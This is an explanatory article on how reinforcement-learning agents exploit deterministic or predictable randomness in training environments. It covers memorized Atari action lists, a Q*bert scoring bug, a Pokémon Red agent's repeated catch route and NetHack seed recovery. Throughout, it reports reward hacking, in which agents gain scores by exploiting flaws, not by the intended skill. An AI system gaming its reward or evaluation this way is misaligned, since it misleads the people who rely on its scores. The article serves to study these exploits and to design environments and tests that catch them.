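# How agents exploit hidden determinism and randomness flaws in training environments

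## Where an environment's randomness comes from and how it can fail

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, the agent, to collect reward through trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a game, simulator or other task that takes in each action and returns an observation and a reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, and an episode is one run of the environment from start to end. Murphy (2025) states in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over everything random in the process.

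That average is only as reliable as the randomness behind it. In a stochastic environment, the same start and actions can give different results, so a policy has to cope with different outcomes, whereas in a deterministic environment they always give the same result. Many environments look stochastic to a person but are deterministic when a program plays them, or they draw their randomness from a source that the agent can memorize, steer or read. The agent can then score well by replaying what worked before instead of responding to what it observes. This is a kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend.

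### The Atari 2600

The Atari 2600, a home games console, is a good example of this because its games became a standard test for agents and the machine is simple. *Atari 2600 Specifications* lists a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of memory. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), the console had no source of entropy, meaning no unpredictable physical process from which a game could take random numbers.

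Programmers used a pseudo-random number generator (PRNG) instead. A PRNG is a fixed procedure whose output looks random but follows entirely from its internal state. The seed is the number that sets its initial state. The usual PRNG on the Atari was a linear feedback shift register, a short row of bits that the program shifts one place at a time. *Pitfall redux* (Trenholme, 2013) gives the rule used in the game *Pitfall!*, whose register holds eight bits, numbered 0 to 7 from the right. At each step, the program computes a new bit from bits 3, 4, 5 and 7. The new bit is 1 if an odd number of those four are 1, and 0 otherwise. The program then shifts the register one place to the left, dropping the old bit 7, and writes the new bit as bit 0.

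Starting from 1, the register goes to 2, 4, 8, 17, 35, 71, 142 and 28, and it visits all 255 nonzero values before returning to 1. The sequence soon looks random, but it is the same every time. Programmers exclude zero because it leads only to itself.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that programmers had to write the seed into the cartridge, where it could never change. To vary the game anyway, they stepped the register once per frame, including during the title screen. Human players take an unpredictable amount of time to start the game, so the register's value when they start is unpredictable too. In the AtariAge forum thread *do emulators nullify randomization routines*, which accousticguitar began in 2007, a programmer called TROGDOR described doing this in a version of Hunt the Wumpus. A player who waits 600 frames gets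 a completely different maze from one who waits 601. TROGDOR also found that the method fails if the player holds the button down while the console powers up, which gives the same first maze every time.

Some games got randomness from the player in other ways. Adventure, in the code posted to that thread, scatters its objects using a counter that advances as the game checks for input. A few games, including Berzerk, read the console's timer chip at startup. The phrase "no source of entropy" is also a little too strong for the physical machine. Omegamatrix (2014), in *startup values of the 2600*, wrote a test cartridge that displays the contents of memory at power-on, and none of the Atari consoles Omegamatrix tried showed all zeros. A careful programmer could perhaps have made a seed from those values.

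Researchers, however, train agents in the Arcade Learning Environment, which is built around Stella, a program that imitates the physical console. According to Machado and colleagues, the agent always begins in the same initial state, which removes any variation from the hardware. The variation from human delay also disappears, because a program with a fixed policy presses the start button on the same frame in every episode. Hausknecht and Stone argue that the player cannot be relied on for randomness when it can memorize a sequence of actions and repeat it exactly.

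The current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Environments*, still describes the Atari games as entirely deterministic and warns that an agent can reach top scores by memorizing actions while ignoring the screen. The platform now registers two versions of each game. Only one adds randomness by sometimes repeating the previous action ("sticky actions"), and the documentation calls the other version the most popular.

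### Writing the randomness down

The Atari is an extreme case of something general. Any simulated environment fits the form

s' = f(s, a, u)

where s is the current state, a is the agent's action, u is a random input and s' is the next state. The function f itself has no randomness in it; all the chance comes in through u. Suppose an action should lead to state A one time in three and to state B otherwise. The program draws u evenly between 0 and 1, moves to A if u is at most 1/3, and moves to B if it is larger.

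In software, u comes from a PRNG with its own state, z. At each step, the program computes both u and the next z from the current z. The pair (s, z) therefore evolves deterministically, and the seed, which is the initial z, determines every random input the PRNG will produce. The environment looks stochastic only to an observer who sees s but not z and encounters a different z each time.

Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, turn this into a method. They point out that most simulators already have this form, with the calls to the random number generator hidden inside the code. Their method draws the random numbers in advance, as a set of "scenarios", and scores every candidate policy on the same ones. Fixing the random numbers is sound under two conditions. The policy may depend on s but never on the random numbers still to come, and there must be enough scenarios for how flexible the policies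 are. For environments with two actions, Ng and Jordan prove that the estimated scores are close to the true ones for all policies at once if the number of scenarios grows polynomially with the "VC dimension" of the set of policies, which is the size of the largest group of states on which the set includes a policy for every possible combination of actions. Policies that can store a separate answer for each situation have a very large VC dimension, so the guarantee covers them only when there are a great many scenarios.

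### Why a list of actions is enough

A closed-loop policy chooses each action in response to what it observes. An open-loop policy, such as a fixed list of actions, ignores observations and depends only on the time step. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, some open-loop policy is always as good as the best closed-loop one.

In a deterministic system, an initial state and a policy generate a unique sequence of states and actions (Bertsekas, 2015, *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming*). Suppose the best closed-loop policy runs once from the fixed start, and its actions are recorded and then replayed without observing the state. The replay begins in the same state with the same action, so it reaches the same second state, and so on to the end. Every reward is also the same, so the recorded list of actions earns exactly what the policy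 earned.

In a deterministic environment, some fixed list of actions does at least as well as a policy that sometimes acts at random. The policy's expected score is an average over the lists of actions it might produce, and at least one of those lists must do as well as the average. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* state that in deterministic problems, open loop is as good as closed loop.

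The argument shows that a good list exists, but not that anybody can find it. The Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so there are more than 10^125 different lists of just 100 steps, and an agent has to search them cleverly or arrive at a good one through a closed-loop policy. Machado and colleagues describe a program, the Brute, that searches for lists directly. An agent can also learn a sensible closed-loop policy in a deterministic game, but nobody can tell from the score alone whether it did.

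### A tree worth 20 or 30

Murphy gives a small numerical example of the difference. The agent makes two moves, each up or down. If it moves down first, it earns 20 regardless of its second move. If it moves up first, it lands in state s2 or s3 with equal probability. In s2, moving up earns 30 and moving down earns nothing. In s3, these rewards are swapped.

An agent that must commit to both moves in advance has four plans. Up-up and up-down each earn 30 half of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 15. Both plans that begin with down earn 20, which is the most an open-loop plan can average. An agent with a closed-loop policy goes up, observes where it has landed and picks the right second move, so it earns 30 every time, 10 more than the best open-loop plan.

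Now let a fixed seed settle the random branch, so that going up leads to the same state in every episode.

| Policy | Branch varies | Branch always s2 | Branch always s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Up, down | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Down, then either | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Up, then look and choose | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the branch always leads to s2, the 10-point advantage of looking disappears, because blindly playing up-up also earns 30. A tester who sees only the score cannot tell the two apart. When the branch is random again, up-up earns only 15, less than the cautious plan it seemed to beat.

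### The kinds of weakness

The simplest failure is to have no randomness at all, as in Atari games when a program plays them from the standard start. An agent that repeats the same list of actions then gets the same result in every episode.

Some environments draw a random first state and are deterministic from then on. A single list of actions may no longer work, but one list for each start will, provided that the agent can tell the starts apart. The first screen is often enough for that. Machado and colleagues object to random starts because the agent can still exploit the determinism of everything that follows.

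The agent's actions can also steer the randomness. This is possible with Adventure's input counter and with any register that advances once per frame while the agent decides how long to wait. Pokémon Red is a better-known example. In Murphy's tree, if the agent could idle before its first move and each idle frame stepped the generator, it could wait for a frame on which going up leads to s2. The designers of these games thought of the player's input as noise, which was reasonable because a person, unlike a program, cannot reliably hit one particular frame out of sixty in a second.

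An environment may also have too few seeds. The size of the generator limits how many are possible. Pitfall!'s register has 255 usable states, while a 32-bit generator has about four billion. But only the seeds the agent encounters matter. Another programmer in the accousticguitar thread worked out that a player who always starts between a tenth and a fifth of a second after power-on will see only about six different mazes. A training run that cycles through ten seeds has the same problem however large its generator is, because an agent with enough capacity can learn each of the ten fixed episodes separately.

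The agent may be able to read the seed or the generator's state, or reconstruct it. The Farama Foundation's page lists the console's 128 bytes of memory as an observation that a user can choose to give the agent, and in a game like Pitfall! the shift register is one of those bytes. Even without that access, eight successive output bits are enough to recover the Pitfall! register, because after eight steps it contains only those bits. Anyone who knows the register's update rule can then compute the rest of the sequence.

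Finally, noise that varies between episodes may still have a pattern that an agent can exploit. Short shift registers are prone to this. If a game steps the Pitfall! register once and reads the whole byte, seven of the eight bits are left over from the previous number, so the new number is always twice the old one or twice the old one plus one, with any overflow dropped. The accousticguitar thread includes a warning about a design in which only four values could follow a given value. An agent can also exploit a simple bias. If going up in Murphy's tree leads to s2 with probability p instead of one half, blind up-up earns 30p on average, which exceeds the safe 20 when p is above two thirds.

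### Memorizing, steering and predicting

An agent can take advantage of these weaknesses in three ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different remedies.

An agent can memorize outcomes without knowing anything about the random number generator. It tries actions and repeats the ones that earned reward, which works as long as the same episode recurs. Fresh seeds usually make the memorized actions stop working.

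Steering the generator means acting to change which random numbers the environment draws. An agent can do this only if its actions or their timing affect the generator, so the obvious remedy is to make the generator independent of both.

An agent predicts the generator when it works out the next random number before acting on it. Fresh seeds don't prevent this if the agent can read the new state as easily as the old one. An agent that predicts isn't necessarily open-loop. It may watch its observations for signs of the generator's state rather than for what is happening in the game, so it could pass a test designed to catch agents that ignore the screen. Prediction can also raise a score above anything that honest play could reach. If the task is to call a fair coin before it lands, every ordinary policy is right half the time on average, but an agent that can compute the next toss is right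 every time. In Murphy's tree, prediction gains nothing, because an agent that looks before its second move already gets 30.

Real cases can combine these. Suppose an agent discovers by trial and error that waiting two frames before a risky move brings the good result. It has steered the random number generator and memorized how to do it, without knowing that the generator exists.

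## Memorizing action sequences in deterministic Atari games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced ALE as a test of general ability, with hundreds of Atari games behind a single interface. The agent receives the screen as an image up to 60 times a second, and its reward is the points it scores.

The ALE is more repeatable than the emulator inside it. According to Machado and colleagues, resetting the emulator can leave different values in its timers, registers and memory, depending on the game, and the ALE includes code that removes these differences. This makes experiments easy to reproduce, and it also lets an agent play a sequence of actions, change one of them in the next episode and see what difference the change makes. Most research on how well agents can play by exploiting this repeatability dates from 2015 to 2018, when Atari games were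 a leading test for deep reinforcement learning.

### How the Brute works

The Brute searches directly for lists of actions and stores every episode it has played in a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is a history, the complete sequence of actions and screens up to that point. The program uses the screens only to tell histories apart. Two episodes that differ in one early action stay on separate branches, even if the game later looks identical in both.

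Determinism makes the Brute's search practical. If an action from a given node always leads to the same screen and reward, the Brute has to try it only once to know its result. In a stochastic game, it would have to try the action many times to estimate the probability of each outcome, and it would struggle even to get back to the node. If each step had two equally likely outcomes, an agent repeating the same 20 actions would reach the same history about once in a million attempts.

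After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the last node to the root and updates the value of every action it took. In a deterministic game the rule is

value(h, a) = r + the highest value(h′, b) over all actions b

where h is the history, a is the action taken there, r is the reward it brought and h′ is the history it led to. An action that the Brute has never tried has a value of minus infinity, and the end of the game has a value of zero. Each value is a lower bound. It is the best total that the agent has actually achieved from that point, and further exploration can only raise it.

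Suppose the first episode is left, fire, fire, and the only reward is 10 points for the second action. The Brute works backwards, giving the third action a value of 0, the second 10 and the first 10. In the next episode, it repeats "left" but then happens to go right, which earns nothing, and then fires, which earns 30. The best continuation after "left" is now worth 30 instead of 10, so the Brute plays left, right, fire until it finds a higher-scoring sequence.

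The agent finds better branches by occasionally taking random actions, which become rarer at nodes it has visited often. Machado and colleagues list the probability of a random action in their experiments as 0.005/log(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier visits to the node. (Their description of the algorithm gives 0.05/log(n + 1), which is about ten times higher.) At the lower rate, a node with 1,000 earlier visits gets a random action about once in 1,400 visits. The agent makes 12 decisions a second, so along a path of nodes with about that many visits, it departs from its memorized sequence about once every two minutes of play.

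If the random action is new, the Brute enters a part of the tree where every action has a value of minus infinity. It breaks ties at random, so it plays randomly until the game ends. Each experiment is therefore a proven opening followed by a random ending, and the Brute adopts the new ending if it earns more than the old one.

Machado and colleagues note that the Brute resembles an older method, the trajectory tree. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) developed it in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* for environments whose full state the agent cannot see (POMDPs). To build a tree, they use a simulator to sample one outcome of every action at every node, down to a fixed depth. Any policy traces a path through the tree, so a single tree can score every policy under consideration. Because outcomes vary, they average the results over many trees. For a finite set of policies,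 the number of trees needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

In a deterministic environment all of these trees would be identical, so one would be enough, and the Brute in effect fills in parts of that one tree. It must start every episode at the root, while Kearns and colleagues can query the simulator at any state. More importantly, Kearns and colleagues choose from a restricted class of policies, which lets them prove that a good score on the sampled trees will hold up on new ones. The Brute can choose any list of actions, and nothing ensures that its choice would work if the game varied.

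### Scores after 50 million frames

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods that, unlike it, use the screen. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that uses the image to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Their version of Sarsa, an older method, makes similar estimates from hand-designed features describing the positions of colored blobs on the screen. All three played the deterministic ALE for 50 million frames, in episodes of at most five minutes, and held each action for five frames. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, with 24 runs each for the Brute and Sarsa and five for DQN.

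| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, even though it learns nothing about either game. It scored clearly lower than DQN in the other three games. These averages are slightly lower than the scores of its best action sequences, because they include episodes that its own random actions spoiled.

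*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2015), an extended abstract of the 2013 paper, had earlier reported a much better result for the Brute, which beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. The evaluation protocol was different, so this count is not directly comparable with the table above. It still shows how misleading a deterministic benchmark could be, since a ranking by score would have put a program with no skill first in most games.

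### Why it wins in some games and fails in others

Each of the five games has a good list of actions. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, DQN averages 32.2 points. Replaying the actions from one of its better episodes would earn the same score, so the Brute scored 1.1 because it failed to find such a list.

Machado and colleagues designed the Brute around the observation that in most Atari games a single action has little effect, while longer-term goals matter a lot, so following a few promising paths works better than exploring every detail. They don't explain the results game by game, but the Brute's search method suggests a reason. In Space Invaders, a player who moves and fires at random hits something fairly often, so a random ending has a decent chance of beating the old one. In Freeway, the chicken scores only after getting all the way across, which random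 movements rarely achieve. Almost every random ending therefore scores zero, which gives the Brute no way to separate promising endings from hopeless ones.

The Brute also cannot apply what it finds to new situations. Once DQN has learned to line up with an enemy in Beam Rider and shoot it, it can do the same to the next enemy, but the Brute has to discover each shot separately. It gets few attempts, because 50 million frames amount to about 2,800 full-length episodes.

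A similar method did well even in a game with some randomness. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), which introduced a benchmark based on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, includes an algorithm called JERK that ignores the screen. JERK explores with a simple script and replays its best action sequences more often as training goes on. Because the same sequence can earn different rewards in different episodes, JERK tracks each sequence's average reward. The paper reports that JERK scored higher than PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, when PPO had no prior training on other levels.

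### Long pauses between decisions

When an agent acts less often, the list of actions it needs is shorter and so easier to find. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, varied the frame skip, the number of frames an agent repeats an action before choosing again. They evolved neural networks to play six games with frame skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180. Agents did best with a skip of 180 in Seaquest, deciding only once every three seconds, and with a skip of 60 in Space Invaders and Beam Rider. Short skips worked best in Pong and Breakout, which need fine control to hit the ball, and agents with a skip of 180 never scored a point in Breakout.

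An episode could last 50,000 frames, so an agent with a frame skip of 180 made fewer than 280 decisions. Machado and colleagues cite the study by Braylan and colleagues as evidence that agents can reach top scores by memorizing a sequence of actions. Braylan and colleagues never mention determinism. They suggest that long skips broaden exploration and help a network connect events that are far apart in time.

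Memorization is a plausible explanation. An agent that holds one action for three seconds can't respond to anything that happens in the meantime, so it has to rely on the game unfolding as it did before. Braylan and colleagues' scoring also suits a memorizing agent, since they used the highest score that any agent had reached in a single episode so far. But their networks received the screen as input at each decision, and nobody altered the game to test whether the networks used that input. Deciding less often may also help for reasons other than memorization. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists better policies among the advantages of frame skipping on many Atari games, with skips as high as 180.

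### A million points in Q*bert

Precise timing can also trigger bugs that a human player would be unlikely to hit. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found one such bug in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. They trained a neural network with an evolution strategy. In each round, they made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's 1.7 million parameters, let each copy play one episode and averaged the 50 best copies to form the next network, so a copy could influence the next round after a single lucky episode.

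One of the resulting agents completes the first level and then jumps between platforms, seemingly at random. The game doesn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the agent quickly collects close to a million points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happens.

The agent played 30 test episodes, each beginning with up to 30 steps of doing nothing, and got a low score in 22 of them. Its average of 263,242 therefore combines a few enormous scores with many small ones and is not typical of either group. Because the network always picks its highest-rated action and the game is deterministic, a given starting delay either always triggers the bug or never does. The agent had found a routine that worked from some starting points, and it could not adjust when the delay shifted the game's timing slightly. Machado and colleagues had already warned in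 2017, citing a personal communication from Ziyu Wang, that perfectly timed actions could exploit bugs in Q*bert, though it is unclear whether they meant the same bug.

Another Q*bert agent from the same experiments found a trick that depends less on timing. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns enough points for an extra life to replace the one the agent just lost, and the agent keeps repeating this. This is also reward hacking, but it exploits the enemy's behavior, so it could well still work with some randomness in the game.

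The ordinary Q*bert results also look like fixed routines. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested two evolution strategies on the game, with three training runs each, and measured every run at an early and a late stage. In nine of these twelve tests, the agent got the same score in all 30 episodes despite the random delays. An agent responding to 30 different situations would be unlikely to get the same score every time.

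### Whether ordinary agents memorize

The Brute was designed to memorize, and researchers don't usually train agents with evolution strategies. It is less clear what a DQN or similar agent learns from a deterministic game.

Memorized action sequences can't easily explain DQN's scores in the table above. During those episodes, 1 percent of its actions were random, or about 36 in a full five-minute episode. Hausknecht and Stone found that half that rate was enough to derail an evolved network known to memorize action sequences. Machado and colleagues also trained all three methods with sticky actions, and DQN's scores barely changed while the Brute's collapsed. DQN learned from scratch in the noisy version, so this second result shows only that it can do without determinism. An agent trained in the deterministic game might still have come to depend on it.

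In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents with three other common algorithms (A2C, ACKTR and PPO) on five Atari games without sticky actions, using ten random seeds for each combination of algorithm and game. Each trained agent then played 100 games. The scores varied widely. In Breakout, they covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. In Q*bert, A2C's scores fell into two clusters, and its average of about 2,425 was one of the scores it was least likely to get. These agents were clearly not replaying a single list of actions. However, such algorithms normally choose actions at random according to learned probabilities, so the variation may have come from the agents themselves and is weak evidence of how well they respond to a changed situation.

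Testing whether an agent has memorized a sequence of actions requires changing the game. For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of Amidar, a game in which the player earns points for covering the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They trained a DQN that always started from the same position, then tested it with one line already filled in. This should have made the level slightly easier to complete, but the agent's reward fell by about 90%.

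A fixed list of actions would have done much better. The enemies in this version follow a fixed schedule, and a filled line doesn't block the player. An agent that blindly replayed its old actions would have met the same enemies at the same moments and lost only the points for that one line. The DQN must therefore have been responding to the screen, and the unfamiliar image disrupted its play. Its policy was closed-loop but worked only on screens very similar to those from training.

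In other tests, agents seem more to replay actions from training. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018) describes adding a pellet right beside a trained agent's route in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent ignored it and continued with the actions it had used in training. In Space Invaders, an agent had learned to shoot from the far left, which cleared the ships in a triangular pattern. When the researchers inverted the triangle, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. The paper calls this memorization, though the evidence is a few hand-made examples.

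These studies suggest that ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents seldom learn a pure list of actions, although they could. Instead, they often learn responses to familiar screens. Those responses are all an agent needs in a deterministic game with a fixed start, because if it follows its policy without random actions, it sees the same screens in every episode. Witty and colleagues call this kind of success "repetition" and regard it as the weakest form of generalization. They note that much of the field implicitly measures only repetition.

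### How researchers use the games now

Atari games are still widely used. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, presents the ALE as a standard benchmark set. Researchers also use the games to study how agents work, as well as to rank them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks which objects on the screen agents attend to, and changes the colors of the bricks in Breakout to see which training algorithms handle the change best. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built new Atari-style games to study how agents use memory. Each game has one version that shows the agent the full state and another that hides part of it.

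The standard training protocol now runs for 200 million frames and uses sticky actions, which give a 25 percent chance at each step that the previous action repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) trained agents this way and tested them on 32 modified tasks from 17 games, focusing on simplifications of the originals. Scores dropped on most of the tasks. These agents could not have relied on a fixed list of actions, so the fragility that Witty and colleagues found in Amidar probably has other causes besides determinism.

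## Steering a random number generator through one's own actions

The Brute's lists of actions work because an Atari game played from the standard start always responds the same way to the same actions. Other games vary only because the player's inputs or timing vary, since their random number generator advances with every button press or every frame. A program that can repeat its inputs exactly can therefore choose the outcome.

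### A generator small enough to write out

Suppose a game's generator has 16 possible values and follows the rule

x → (5x + 3) mod 16

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. This is a linear congruential generator (LCG), a common type that multiplies the last number by one constant, adds another and keeps the remainder. Every input moves x one step along. When the player throws a ball at a wild creature, the game checks the current x and grants a catch if it is 0 or 1. That is two values out of 16, so the catch has a nominal chance of 1 in 8.

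Starting from 0, the generator runs through

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then returns to 0. A player who knows the current value can count the steps to the next catch. From 4, three wasted inputs lead to 1. The worst value is 8, which comes just after 1 and leaves the player eight inputs away from 0. The average wait over all 16 values is about 3.6 inputs. A 1-in-8 chance has become a certainty, at a cost of at most eight wasted inputs.

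A player who doesn't know the generator exists can do just as well if every episode starts from the same value. If that value is 5, anyone who tries different delays will eventually waste five inputs, throw and succeed. The same delay will then work in every later episode.

In some games the random number generator advances with time, so the player steers it by waiting. According to Scientific American's *These math tricks can make rare Pokémon appear out of nowhere*, Pokémon Emerald always starts from a seed of zero and changes its random value about 60 times a second. Forbidden Tempura (2024), in *What Is Going on Inside Their Head*, gives the rule for the game's main generator, a linear congruential generator with 32 bits of state. A full cycle would take more than two years at that speed, but a player rarely needs much of it, because an outcome with a 1-in-100 chance comes up about every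 two seconds. Kondhalkar (2025), in *PokéAgent Challenge (NeurIPS 2025)*, describes a competition track in which AI agents try to finish Emerald quickly.

### How speedrunners choose their luck

Speedrunners, who try to complete a game as fast as possible, call this luck manipulation. Glitch City Wiki's *Luck manipulation* describes two ways of doing it. One is a tool-assisted run, in which the player builds up the inputs frame by frame on an emulator until every random event has the outcome they want. The finished run is a file of inputs that an emulator can play back, which makes it an open-loop policy. It may fail on another emulator with slightly different timing.

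Someone playing live has to press the buttons on the right frames by hand. Players usually save and restart the console, which puts the generator in a known state because many games don't store the generator's state in the save file. They also hold a button down before the game can accept it, so that the press registers on the first possible frame. One standard goal is to meet a particular wild Pokémon and catch it with the first ball.

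Glitch City Wiki's *Luck manipulation (Generation I)* explains how a player's actions can steer the random number generator in Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game. The generator consists of two bytes, both zero at startup. Each update adds the value of a hardware counter, the divider register, to the first byte and subtracts it from the second, with small corrections for carried digits. The counter ticks 16,384 times a second. The game updates both bytes once per frame and again whenever it needs a random number.

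Button presses affect this calculation only indirectly, by changing its timing. When the player takes a step, the game draws a new row or column of the map. This delays that frame's update by about eight ticks, so the update usually adds 8 more than it otherwise would. Pressing A between steps takes two frames because the game checks for a hidden item. The game also uses up random numbers when choosing where other characters on the screen walk.

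These small shifts determine what the player meets. On each step through grass, a wild Pokémon appears if the first byte is below a threshold for the area, and the second byte sets which one. The game calculates whether a thrown ball succeeds after displaying a message that includes the player's name, so the length of the name can affect the result. Speedrunners find most of their routes by having a computer search possible inputs.

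### The Pokémon Red agent that always took the same detour

The YouTube video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the programmer Peter Whidden, presents an agent that seems to have found such a route without help. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* gives a written account. The agent received the screen image and pressed buttons, as a person would. Whidden ran 40 sessions at a time, each lasting two hours of game time, and rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens and for the combined level of the Pokémon in its party.

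Whidden noticed that the agent always followed the same path from Pallet Town, where the game begins, to its first encounter with a wild Pokémon. This exact series of inputs guaranteed a catch with a single ball, which explained a route that had seemed to make no sense.

*Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is possible. Encounters, critical hits and much else in the game appear random, but the player's input influences the random number generator, so a player who behaves deterministically faces a deterministic game. The paper cites the video by Whidden, who is also one of its authors, and adds that an agent could use a specific sequence of inputs to meet a strong Pokémon and catch it on the first try. It doesn't report that its own agents did this.

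The environment that Pleines and colleagues built holds each button for 8 frames and releases it for 16, so decisions fall 24 frames apart and the agent can't mistime a press or wait for a single frame. It doesn't need to control timing this finely, because seven buttons allow 16,807 different sequences over five decisions. If even a small share of these sequences leave the generator in different states, a few will probably produce an outcome that has a 1-in-100 chance.

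### What the agent had learned

Whidden observed the agent repeating the same path and the same catch. The inference that the path caused the catch is a good one, because it fits how the generator works. But GamesRadar gives no catch rates and no comparison with episodes in which the agent strayed from the path.

GamesRadar goes further and credits the agent with learning "the very art of RNG [random number generator] manipulation". The account doesn't show that the agent represented the generator in any form. The agent saw the screen but not the two bytes or the divider register, and repeating actions that had been rewarded is enough to explain what it did.

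Early in training, an agent wanders more or less at random. In a few episodes it catches a Pokémon with its first ball, which raises its party's level and earns reward. The training algorithm then makes every action before the catch slightly more likely, including the pointless ones. In Pokémon Red the same inputs produce the same catch, so each repetition strengthens the whole sequence. In a stochastic game, a pointless detour would soon lose this credit because the next few attempts would often end without a catch.

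The agent must repeat its actions very precisely. Pleines and colleagues' agents choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. If such an agent gives the right button a 99 percent chance at each of 50 decisions, it will complete the sequence about 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it will succeed about 95 percent of the time. If Whidden's agent worked the same way, it must have learned to give the right button a probability close to 100 percent at every step.

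### A test that would separate memory from tracking

A tester could find out what such an agent has learned by changing only the generator's state. The table illustrates this test with the toy game, giving each of three players' chance of a catch with one ball. In the last column, the game picks a fresh random x at the moment of the throw.

| Player | Start always 5 | Random start | Fresh x at the throw |
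|---|---|---|---|
| Throws at once | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Wastes five inputs, then throws | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Knows x and waits for 0 or 1 | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |

Only the random start separates the player who memorized a delay from the one who tracks the generator.

For Pokémon Red, the tester would stop training the agent and run it from its usual first screen with each of the 256 values of the divider register. An agent that had memorized its path would walk the same detour every time and catch the Pokémon at about the ordinary rate, whereas one that tracked the generator would change its path to suit the starting value and keep catching the Pokémon. Tracking would be possible only if something on the screen revealed the generator's state. The movements of other characters might do so, and speedrunners already use them as cues, so the tester should make sure the agent can see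 other characters move before its first encounter.

A high catch rate under these conditions might still come from ordinary skill, such as weakening the Pokémon before throwing the ball. To check, the tester could overwrite the generator's two bytes just before the throw. This would remove any benefit of tracking the generator without affecting the benefit of skill.

The tools for this largely exist. *The Environment*, which describes a reinforcement learning project on Pokémon, shows code that sends the agent's button presses to PyBoy, a Game Boy emulator. For a different game, PyBoy's *Pokemon Pinball wrapper* documents a reset option that sets the divider register to a chosen value or randomizes it. Glitch City Wiki lists only three emulators that reproduce the register properly, and PyBoy isn't among them. A path learned in PyBoy might therefore fail on a real Game Boy, which would be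 a sign of memorization.

Neither GamesRadar nor Pleines and colleagues report a test like this. Pleines and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address generalization, since their agents always started from a fixed state. Memorization seems much more likely for Whidden's agent, because trial and error leads directly to it and the screen shows so little about the generator.

### Working out the seed in NetHack

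Some NetHack players have calculated the random number generator's state while playing, instead of relying on trial and error. NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the level layouts, items and fights all depend on random numbers.

TAEB's *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* (2009) describes how a player called Adeon worked out the seed of a game on a public server by observing random effects. Adeon could then skip unwanted numbers by taking actions that use up random numbers without advancing the game. According to NetHackWiki's *Random number generator*, the server had been using the current time in seconds as its seed. Its operators switched to an unpredictable seed from the operating system and began to reseed the generator periodically during play, so that a player could not collect enough numbers before the state changed.

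In 2019, the makers of a bot called SWAGGINZZZ beat the same server again. Their account, *SWAGGINZZZ*, explains that a 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion different games. They generated the start of every game for one character type, the Tourist, who begins with an unusually large number of random items, and stored the results in a database of about 100 gigabytes. When a real game began, they looked up the Tourist's belongings in the database and found the seed almost immediately.

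The bot then planned on a private copy of the game. It attempted one stage, such as getting a wish from a fountain, and if the attempt failed, it advanced the generator by one number and tried again. In the real game, it advanced the generator by walking into a wall, which uses up a random number but no game time, like the wasted inputs in the toy game. The bot won in 7 minutes and 15 seconds, although a person had played the first six minutes to find a suitable fountain.

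The seed was unpredictable, but the character's belongings revealed it. The plan needed one seed to last the whole game, so the server presumably wasn't periodically reseeding that version of NetHack.

### Seeds in the NetHack Learning Environment

Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, turned NetHack into an environment for training agents and added code to control its seeds. In their main experiments, they changed the seed after every training episode. They ask other researchers to report an average score over 1,000 episodes with unseen seeds. They want to make it very unlikely that an agent faces exactly the same situation twice, so that it has to learn skills that carry over to new dungeons. The current package, NetHack-LE, also generates a new dungeon at each reset.

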